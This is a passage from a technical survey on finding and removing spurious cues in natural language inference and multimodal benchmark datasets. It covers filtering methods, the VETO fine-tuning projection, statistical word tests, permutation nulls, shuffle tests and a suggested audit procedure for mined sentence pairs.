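*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets (2022)* proposes z-filtering, which filters examples as they are added to a dataset instead of removing them from a finished one. For each batch, the filter finds the features that are biased towards a label among the examples accepted so far, and rejects new examples that contain them. In the case above, if it accepted too many A pairs early on, it would reject more A pairs until the B pairs caught up.

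Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, studied a medical inference dataset in which physicians wrote hypotheses about patients' notes. Contradictions often asserted good health, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm". They used AFLite to divide the data into easy and difficult parts, then tested a fastText classifier trained on the original hypotheses alone.

| Test data | All examples | Difficult part | Most common label, difficult part |
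| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development set | 65% | 46% | 35% |
| Test set | 63% | 40% | 37% |

The classifier learned the original cues, so it would have scored below the baseline in the last column if filtering had reversed most of them. It scored above that baseline on both sets, though only barely on the test set, so AFLite weakened the cues overall, although some individual words' cues may have reversed.

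### What training can teach a model about filtered questions

The filters for Discovery and SNLI used classifiers trained on the dataset being filtered, so they could find patterns specific to that dataset. Builders of image and video benchmarks often use a simpler method called blind filtering, in which they run an existing model on each question without the image or video and remove the questions it answers correctly. This can miss shortcuts that the model would learn if it were trained on the remaining questions.

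Brown and colleagues measured the difference with Qwen2-7B, a language model that received only text. It gave the correct option an average probability of 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a benchmark about space in videos, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose builders had already used blind filtering. Training on some of each benchmark's questions raised the average on the remaining questions by 13.6 points for VSI-Bench but only 5.4 for MMStar, so VSI-Bench was more vulnerable to shortcuts learned in training, even though the two benchmarks had looked equally safe beforehand.

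VSI-Bench has regularities that no model could know in advance. For example, over half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from the same templates. Its score with video rose by 20.4 points, and its score without video rose by 18.8.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether blind filtering of the training data prevents this. A VideoLLM is a language model that also accepts video. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their clips came from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a collection of short videos with labels such as "Moving [something] up". They turned each clip into a question with four (sometimes three) options that named the same objects but described different events, such as moving a cup up or down.

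Shin and colleagues asked the model each question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and removed the question if the model was right all three times. This removed 10.4% of the training questions and left 56,922. They filtered the test questions the same way.

The filtered test set contains a small reversed cue. Without video, the untrained model scored 19.3% on it, below the 25.7% expected from guessing, because the filter had deleted only questions that the model got right. A new model could exploit this by avoiding the option that the untrained model chose. With four options, choosing at random among the other three would be right about 27% of the time (80.7% divided by three), only slightly more often than guessing.

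Fine-tuning on the filtered questions had a much larger effect. Shin and colleagues also tested the model on Perception Test, another video benchmark, which they filtered in the same way. Its videos are different, and each question has three options that don't follow the SSv2 templates.

| Test | Model | With video | Text only | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSv2 | before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% | 25.7% |
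| SSv2 | after fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% | 25.7% |
| Perception Test | before fine-tuning | 61.1% | 21.3% | 33.3% |
| Perception Test | after fine-tuning | 61.1% | 38.3% | 33.3% |

After training, the model could answer half of the SSv2 questions without the video. Its text-only accuracy was already far above chance after one pass over the data. It was also far above chance after training on only 1,000 questions, and it rose with more data. All seven VideoLLMs that Shin and colleagues tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and each gained at least 20 points from text alone.

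Shin and colleagues don't identify the regularity responsible. Reshuffling the options on every pass left text-only accuracy at 49.4%, which rules out the position of the correct answer. One candidate is the way they built the options. They grouped the SSv2 labels into 16 families of similar events, eight of which had only two members, such as opening and closing. For those eight, they added two options from similar families to make four, and the added options were never correct. A model that learned to recognise them could guess between the other two, which alone would bring its accuracy on the whole test set to about 36%. Learning which events are most common could add more. A blind filter couldn't have caught this, because the untrained model had no way to identify the added options.

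Results on two datasets without templates fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on them raised text-only accuracy by 8.1 and 11.6 points, against 30.5 on SSv2.

On Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17 points, but 12 of those only brought it from 21.3% up to the level of guessing. Any change that made the model's text-only answers less like its old ones could have produced those 12 points. The remaining 5 are better evidence that the model had learned something usable from text.

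Another experiment shows more directly that the fine-tuned model relied less on the video. Shin and colleagues blocked the connections through which the text positions in the network receive information from the video. On Perception Test, the original model then kept only 25% of its correct answers, while the fine-tuned one kept 46%. Fine-tuning still raised accuracy with video on four of five further benchmarks of unfamiliar videos, and lowered it by 1.5 points on the other.

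### When a learned prior is a defect

Learning to predict answers from text isn't necessarily a mistake. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(answer | video, text) ∝ *P*(video | answer, text) · *P*(answer | text).

The last factor is the prior, meaning what the text suggests without the video. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that a model which learns this prior and combines it with the video is doing what it was trained to do. They argue that the prior becomes a problem if the regularity behind it doesn't hold elsewhere, or if the video no longer influences the answer.

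A prior can do harm by outweighing correct evidence. Suppose there are two options, the text favours the first by 80 to 20, and the video favours the second by 3 to 1. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 1 against 0.2 × 3, so the model gives the first option a probability of 0.8/1.4, or 57%, and chooses it. This is the right choice if the 80:20 split holds for the questions at hand. If the two options are in fact equally likely, the model should give the second a probability of 75% and choose that instead.

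On SSv2, the fine-tuned model still used the video, since blocking it cut accuracy from 89.6% to 49.5%. The prior failed when the options changed. By this argument, a model can reasonably learn the link between "unfortunately" and bad news as a prior, since that link probably holds in most English text. The same reason doesn't apply to a pattern that comes from the wording of one dataset's options.

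### Keeping fine-tuning away from text-only directions

Shin and colleagues' remedy, Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection (VETO), changes the training instead of the data. It builds on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes (*W* + *BA*)*h* for an input vector *h*.

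VETO works as follows:

1. Run the original model on 400 questions without video, and record the vectors *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ that enter each weight matrix.
2. Compute *C* = (1/*n*) Σ *hᵢhᵢ*ᵀ, and find its eigenvectors. These are the directions along which the recorded vectors are concentrated, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly.
3. Keep the fewest eigenvectors whose eigenvalues add up to 95% of the total, and make them the columns of a matrix *U*. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this takes about 250 directions out of 3,584 on average.
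4. After every training step, replace *A* with *AP*, where *P* = *I* − *UU*ᵀ.

The matrix *P* removes the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions. If *u* lies entirely within them, then *Pu* = 0, and so

(*W* + *BAP*)*u* = *Wu*.

The layer therefore responds to *u* exactly as it did before fine-tuning. For example, suppose text-only vectors in two dimensions all lie along the first axis and *A* is the row (3, 2). The projection changes *A* to (0, 2), so the update adds nothing for a text-only input such as (5, 0). If a video moves the input to (5, 1), the projected *A* gives 2, and the model can learn from that difference.

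Real inputs behave somewhat like this. The chosen directions contain 95% of the text positions' squared length without the video and 88% with it, so the update can respond to a limited extent to what the video changes.

The next table compares VETO with other ways of training the same model on SSv2. Learned-Mixin +H is a variant of product-of-experts training in which the shallow model is text-only.

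| Training | With video | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| VETO | 89.2% | 25.3% |
| Equally many random directions | 89.6% | 49.6% |
| Projection once, after training | 82.4% | 21.6% |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 83.4% | 32.6% |

VETO reduced text-only accuracy to chance but barely lowered accuracy with video, so the model could learn the task without the shortcut. Blocking random directions had no effect, so the choice of directions matters. Projecting only once, at the end, lowered accuracy by 7 points because the model had already come to depend on what the projection removed.

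On Perception Test, VETO scored 64.3% with video, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 61.1%. VETO also led on the five other benchmarks by 1.5 to 3.4 points.

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the directions in *U*. The 5% of the text-only vectors' squared length outside those directions can still carry a shortcut, and this share is larger on unfamiliar text. On the six benchmarks other than SSv2, the directions captured only 78% to 84% of the squared length. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% reduced text-only accuracy on SSv2 to 20.4% without lowering accuracy with video. Shin and colleagues tested the method only with LoRA and multiple-choice questions.

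VETO also blocks legitimate new uses of the text along with shortcuts, because it preserves what the model already knew but blocks anything else it might learn along those directions. This may do little harm to a video model that already understands English. Mined pairs would be harder to handle, because someone would have to decide which part of the input to withhold when recording the vectors. If they withheld the first sentence, the projection would make it harder for the model to learn cues found only in the second. Those include leftovers like the "very" in "Very, very cold.", but also legitimate cues like the bad news that follows "unfortunately".

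## How to test for leftover shortcuts

The classifiers that did the filtering are poor at finding the shortcuts that remain. On DiscoveryHard, the fastText models would score 0% on the pairs they had judged, but only because the filter deleted every pair they got right, so the score gives no information about the surviving pairs. A useful test needs a newly trained classifier, different features, or the trained model itself. The simplest test is to count words.

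### Counting single words

Gardner and colleagues turned their model of biased selection into a statistical test. If a word has no association with a label, the share of its occurrences with that label should be close to *p*₀, which is one divided by the number of labels when the labels are equally common. For a word that occurs *n* times and has the label in a share *p̂* of them, the test computes

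*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

which is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares.

Suppose there are two labels, and examples containing a certain word have label A 56% of the time. With 400 such examples, the standard error is 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so *z* = 0.06/0.025 = 2.4. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.005 and *z* = 12.

A single word would reach a *z* of 2.4 by chance less than 1% of the time. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some 230 of them would reach 2.4 even if none were associated with the label. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the cutoff to about 5. The word with 10,000 occurrences is far above this cutoff, and the one with 400 is below it.

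The test measures how strong the evidence for a cue is, not how strongly the cue predicts the label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest *z* for the neutral label because they are very common and slightly skewed toward it. With two labels, a word that occurs 10,000 times reaches the cutoff if 52.5% of its occurrences have the same label, though it barely helps a classifier. A word that occurs 20 times, always with the same label, has a *z* of only 4.5, so the test misses it, even though a classifier could combine hundreds of such words.

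The test needs some changes when mined pairs have many markers. DiscoveryHard has 174 equally common markers, so *p*₀ is 0.57%. Testing 28,000 words against every marker takes about 4.9 million tests, which raises the cutoff to about 5.9. A word with 10,000 occurrences should appear about 57 times with each marker by chance, and the test would flag it if it appeared with one marker about 102 times or more. For rarer words, the expected counts are too small for the formula's normal approximation, so an exact binomial test is safer.

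The test should also be two-sided, because deletion can leave a word that never occurs with a particular marker. With two labels, a shortage under one shows up as an excess under the other, but with 174 labels the excess is spread too thinly to detect. A word must occur in about 3,600 pairs before its complete absence from one marker is significant by an exact test.

The formula assumes that occurrences are independent, but in web text they are not. If the same advertisement appears on 50 pages, its words count 50 times. Removing duplicates first and counting each word only once per page avoids most of this inflation.

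The test can also check a filter, if the filtered set is compared with an unfiltered set of the same size. Discarding three quarters of the data at random halves every *z*, so a word's *z* can fall from 8 to 4 without any change in its skew. Gardner and colleagues tested SNLI examples that Dataset Cartography had classed as ambiguous because the model's confidence in them varied a lot during training. They balanced the labels and compared these examples with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words above the cutoff, including among the mildly skewed words.

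Counting words in each sentence separately misses cues that depend on both sentences. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched for such cues by learning a grammar that generates both sentences of a pair at once, aligning words in one with words in the other. They then ranked the aligned fragments by mutual information, which measures how much a fragment reveals about the label. In SNLI, 1,235 of the training pairs they sampled replaced "man" with "woman", "dog" with "cat" or made a similar substitution, and 91.1% of those pairs were contradictions, a pattern that neither word reveals alone.

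The method treats the second sentence as an edited version of the first. This suits SNLI and paraphrase datasets better than consecutive sentences from a web page, which often share few words. The method also takes a lot of computation. Friedman and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths had a product below 225, which excludes even a pair of 15-word sentences.

### Retraining shallow classifiers

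A classifier can combine weak cues that a test of single words misses. After filtering, the classifier has to be retrained from scratch on the first sentence alone, on the second alone, and on both together. It should also receive features the filter did not use, since these can reveal cues the filter missed, as the six style features did after AFLite. For mined pairs, obvious candidates are sentence length, punctuation, and the number of words the two sentences share.

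Related items should stay together in one fold. In consecutive text, the second sentence of one pair can be the first sentence of the next, and pairs from one page share names and topics. If these pairs fall on both sides of the split, a classifier can recognise the page instead of finding a general cue. Namjoo and colleagues kept the true and false answers to each question in the same fold. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of the split on VSI-Bench, the benchmark about space in videos. Without the video, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) scored 43.0 when they assigned questions to folds at random and 38.8 when they kept all questions about one scene together.

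Features can leak the label even when the folds are split correctly. Some of the forest's features were statistics about answers in the training folds, such as the average size of a dishwasher. Using such statistics is legitimate in an audit, but looking up the one for the held-out question's own correct answer would reveal the label. To check for this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the held-out fold's labels and confirming that none of its feature values change.

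To decide whether a low score differs from chance, one can compare it with a permutation null. This is the distribution of scores that the same procedure produces when the labels are random:

1. Shuffle the labels.
2. Repeat the whole procedure, including the division into folds and the training.
3. Record the score, and repeat *N* times.
4. If *g* of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (*g* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

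To shuffle the labels of the 476 answer pairs that Audit-Prune kept, Namjoo and colleagues randomly chose which answer in each pair to call true. Over 10,000 repetitions, the AUC averaged 0.496 with a standard deviation of 0.020. The AUC with the real labels was 0.528 (p = 0.048), so the remaining signal is at the edge of what the test can detect. The full benchmark's AUC of 0.715 had a p-value of 0.0001, the lowest possible with 10,000 repetitions.

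Skipping parts of step 2 distorts the result. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leaks in biomedical models, retrains the model under each permutation because this keeps the false-alarm rate at its intended level. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) reports an average null score of 0.471 in an early version, where chance was 0.5. The folds had been balanced using the original labels, so they no longer matched the shuffled ones. Rebuilding the folds for each permutation raised the average to 0.499.

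Restricting the shuffle can reveal where a cue comes from. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) tested a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from how people walk. Its AUC was 0.908 with the real labels and averaged 0.498 when all the labels were shuffled. When labels were shuffled only within each recording site, the average was 0.867. One site had recorded only patients and another only healthy people, so 98 of the 133 labels never changed, and recognising the site was enough for a high score. The corresponding test for mined pairs would shuffle markers only within each website. If accuracy stays high, the classifier is mostly recognising the website.

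Statistical significance is not informative in a large dataset. With 1.74 million pairs and 174 markers, random guessing would score 0.575% with a standard error of about 0.006 percentage points, so almost any cue is significant. The size of the excess over chance is more useful. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that models did no better with the image than without it on 20.2% of MMStar questions. Shuffling the image-free scores across questions still gave 17.0%, so the excess over chance was only 3.2 points.

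### What partial-input scores leave open

A classifier that sees only one sentence cannot find a cue that requires both. The dataset with the label written in the premise, described earlier, would at least fail a test on the premise alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* also describes one that passes both partial-input tests. It adds one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

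| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word occurs equally often with each label, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label, but the two together always determine it. Giving fastText both texts would not fully expose this pattern. In the nine-cell grid of code word pairs, each label appears once in every row and column. An additive classifier's scores for the correct labels therefore have the same total as its scores for the labels you get by replacing each correct label with the next one in a cycle, so it can't prefer the correct label in all nine cells.

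Real data has milder versions of this problem. A BERT model trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had been getting wrong. In one newly solved pair, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The model saw only "camera" and the hypothesis, and answered "contradiction". In similar training pairs, people near cameras were smiling. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* counts this as an artifact, since a person wouldn't think that a camera contradicts crying. The association lets a model answer without reading most of the premise, though it is arguably a reasonable default about photographs.

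A high partial-input score has the opposite limitation, because a model that could ignore the premise may still use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* tests this directly with 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. A researcher rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one example, a girl walking an ox in a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which changed the correct label for "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

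The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on both texts, with 50 examples for each change of label.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa was right about 73% of the time overall, compared with 16% for fastText given both texts, so RoBERTa clearly used the premise. But the paper's title slightly overstates the result, because RoBERTa failed on more than half of the neutral examples that became entailments.

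Writing such edits by hand limits the test to a few hundred examples. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automatically replaced the premise with one from another example in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. This assumption held for 92% to 100% of the replacements they checked by hand, depending on the dataset.

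Across ten datasets, how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the data. When GPT-3's prompt contained more worked examples, its test accuracy rose but it changed its answers less often, which means it relied less on part of the input.

Mined pairs have no "neutral" marker for unrelated sentences. A researcher could instead replace the first sentence and measure how much the original marker's probability falls. It shouldn't fall much for "personally", which depends mainly on the second sentence, but it should for "therefore".

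### Shuffling the second sentences

In their shuffle test, Sileo and colleagues swapped second sentences among pairs with the same marker. This breaks the link between the two sentences without hiding either one. They shuffled the training and test data separately, so no test pair received a sentence that the classifier had seen in training.

After the shuffle, fastText's accuracy rose by about three points, probably because neighbouring sentences repeat the same evidence. Sileo and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

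Suppose that 20% of the pairs for "preferably" are about cooking, that cooking words occur with no other marker, and that both sentences of a pair always share a topic. Cooking words then reveal the marker in 20% of these pairs. After the shuffle, the two topics are independent, so at least one sentence is about cooking in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the pairs. More pairs now contain a clue, even though the individual sentences are no more informative than before.

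If accuracy falls after the sentence pairs are shuffled, that is evidence that the pairing mattered. In the invented task, "but" joins sentences of different tone, "moreover" joins sentences of the same tone, and all four combinations of tone are equally common. A model that compares the tones is always right. After shuffling, each marker appears with all four combinations equally often, so no model can do better than 50%.

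However, a fall in accuracy after shuffling does not prove that the classifier compares the sentences. In the lopsided version of that task, where 80% of the "but" pairs go from positive to negative, an additive classifier was right 90% of the time. Shuffling makes the two tones independent, so only 64% of the "but" pairs still go from positive to negative, and the best possible accuracy drops to 69.5%. The additive classifier loses about 20 points, even though it never compares the sentences. An additive classifier should therefore go through the same shuffle as a control. FastText's result served as that control for the LSTM model on Discovery.

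The test also doesn't show which kind of link the shuffle destroyed, because shuffling removes shared vocabulary along with cause and contrast. Shuffling only among pairs with the same marker and similar word overlap would partly separate the effect of vocabulary from that of cause and contrast.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Stronger models can exploit cues that fastText misses, but they also have knowledge from their earlier training. The Test-set Stress-Test of Brown and colleagues tries to separate the effects of cues and prior knowledge for benchmarks with images or video. They divide the benchmark's questions into five folds and fine-tune a language model on the text and correct answers of four, without the images or video. They then test it on the fifth, and repeat the process so that each fold is held out once. Finally, they subtract the same model's score before fine-tuning to estimate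 how much it learned from patterns in the benchmark.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that Qwen2-7B assigns to the correct option, and for numerical questions, it measures how close the answer is to the correct value.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
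| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The first two benchmarks build their questions from templates, and the model learned a good deal from the repeated patterns. MMMU's questions are varied and require specialist knowledge. Fine-tuning brought no improvement there, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. A test of GPT-4o alone would have made MMMU look the most exploitable of the four. GPT-4o's success probably comes mostly from knowledge it already had, which deleting patterned questions would not remove.

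A random forest with named features can show which patterns make answers predictable. On VSI-Bench questions about object size, the forest relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model can answer without looking, but ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, so guessing the average works badly. The remedy is to include objects of more varied sizes, which would not have been clear from a predictability score alone.

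The results depend on the metric and the model. On MMMU, the gain was −0.7 points when measured by the probability of the correct option but +5.4 points when measured by accuracy. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, the two models' lists of the 1,000 most exploitable questions overlapped by only about 60%. They treat a small gain as a lower bound, since a stronger model might learn more.

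Their Iterative Bias Pruning deletes the highest-scoring questions in batches and repeats the diagnosis after each batch. Deleting these questions will lower a model's score without video, so they also measured the gap between its scores with and without video. As a control, they deleted the same number of questions at random. The figures are for a video model fine-tuned on questions from the same templates.

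| Version of VSI-Bench | Share deleted | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random deletion | 54% | 12.2–12.4 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, within question types | 54% | 14.1–14.7 |
| Hand-written filters for each question type | 54% | 16.7 |

Only targeted deletions widened the gap, and the hand-written filters widened it most. A lighter version of the pruning, which deleted 19.5% of the questions without balancing question types, left the gap at 12.4, almost the same as after random deletion. On MMMU, deleting 100 questions raised another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5. That increase could have been mistaken for an improvement without the control, in which 1,000 random deletions of 100 questions each gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8.

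The same subtraction could help separate cues that reflect ordinary usage from cues specific to the mined pairs. A language model not trained on the dataset may already predict "unfortunately" before bad news, because people often write that way. If fine-tuning on second sentences then lets it predict "preferably" from words about ovens, it has learned something about where the pairs came from. The separation would be rough, since fine-tuning also teaches the model the task format and improves its predictions from ordinary usage.

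### Challenge sets and reversed cues

None of the tests on the data can show which cues a trained model relies on. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes a synthetic corpus in which five surface statistics separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.562. A model trained on this corpus scored 2.1 points lower when the test answers had misleading surface statistics than when they had neutral ones. The drop was 2.7 points for a model trained on paraphrased data without the cue, so there is no sign that the cue had become a shortcut. But both models scored close to chance on every version of the test, so the experiment might have missed a real effect.

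The right test for a trained model depends on the cue. If the cue is irrelevant, like a director's name in a film review, you can replace it and check whether the prediction stays the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a necessary cue such as "not", because removing it should usually change the answer. The test must then keep the cue and vary the context, which introduces new words and constructions that may also cause errors.

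That is why two test sets for the same cue can give different results, as HANS and the high-overlap MultiNLI examples did for RoBERTa-large. The gap is even wider for the weaker BERT-base. The table gives accuracy on the pairs without entailment.

| Model trained on MultiNLI | HANS | MultiNLI subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

BERT relies almost entirely on word overlap when tested on HANS, but shows only a moderate weakness on the MultiNLI subset. HANS probably overstates the reliance on overlap because its grammar is unfamiliar to the model. The MultiNLI subset may understate it, since other cues from the training data, such as "not", can still lead to the right answer there. Reporting results on both sets is therefore more informative than reporting only one.

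A reversed-cue set, like the one for TruthfulQA with short true answers and long negated false ones, is a harsher version of the same idea. It shows that a model follows the cue when nothing else outweighs it, but not how often that happens in ordinary text. For mined pairs, one could collect cheerful sentences that actually followed "unfortunately", as in "Unfortunately, my sister loved it", and compare the model's accuracy on these and on gloomy ones.

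### Editing a cue out of the text

Changing only the cue gives more direct evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, and a second part has to confirm the association.
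3. The classifier runs on examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. A pattern goes forward only if the classifier predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern but preserves the correct label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. If the edit lowers the probability of the associated label by a clear margin on average, the classifier depends on the pattern.

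Ravuru and Srivastava measure association with the odds ratio. For example, if contradictions make up half of the examples with a pattern (odds of 1) and a quarter of those without it (odds of 1/3), the odds ratio is 3.

Researchers found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including word overlap, negation and the length of the hypothesis. BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model depended on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was 10. A strong association in the data is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model has learned.

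On two sets of film reviews, the method found strongly associated words, with odds ratios averaging about 5, but none of the 13 it could test passed the last step. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise are what a sentiment task is about. The design of the edits also contributes, because an edit that preserves a favourable opinion has to replace "wonderful" with something equally favourable, so a model that adds up favourable words will barely change its answer. The result shows that the model doesn't depend on particular words, but not that it understands the review.

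In a check of 100 accepted edits, six failed to keep the correct label. When several patterns occur together, the edit removes them all, so the measured effect can overstate the effect of any one pattern. Step 1 also covers only patterns that someone can write as a short program, which excludes style and topic.

A test is also suspect if it confirms every hypothesis. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which applies a similar method to image classifiers, the statistical test confirmed all 89 testable first-round hypotheses. The researchers then added a placebo, an edit of the same kind that leaves the cue in place, such as moving a watermark without removing it. The first-round hypotheses still passed, but the test rejected some hypotheses from later rounds. For text, a suitable placebo is a paraphrase that keeps the suspected word. If the paraphrase changes the prediction as much as removing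 the word does, the model is reacting to the editing.

### A procedure for new mined pairs

Most of these tests were designed for annotated datasets or benchmarks, so the following order is a suggestion rather than an established protocol.

1. Before filtering anything, set aside all the pairs from some websites as test data. Collect a second test set with a different pattern, such as "He was, however, late", to catch cues that come from the search rule. If the goal is to recognise relations without markers, label a few hundred such pairs by hand.
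2. Remove duplicates. Test every word against every marker, separately for the first and second sentences, and repeat the test after filtering. Compare the filtered set with a random subset of the same size.
3. Read the pairs behind the strongest cues, and a random sample for each suspicious marker. If 100 random pairs contain no extraction errors, the error rate is probably below 3%. When the search rule is at fault, as with "Very, very cold.", correct the rule and mine again. Keep cues that reflect ordinary usage unless the model is meant to learn only about relations between sentences.
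4. Retrain shallow classifiers on each sentence and on both, with all pairs from a website in one fold. Add features that the filter didn't use. Shuffle the labels across the whole dataset and then within websites, and report how far the real score exceeds each result.
5. Shuffle second sentences among pairs with the same marker, and retrain both an additive classifier and a model that can compare the sentences. If neither loses accuracy, there is little sign that the data teaches anything about relations.
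6. Fine-tune a language model on second sentences alone and subtract its score before fine-tuning. Look at the markers with the largest gains, since their cues are the most likely to be specific to the dataset.
7. Train the intended model on all the pairs, on the filtered pairs, and on equally many random pairs, with several random seeds each. Compare the three on the test data from step 1 and on the tasks the model is for.
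8. For the cues that matter most, edit them out of a few hundred test pairs and add placebo edits. Have a person check a sample of both.

Any further deletion means returning to step 2, because it can reverse a cue that the previous round had balanced.
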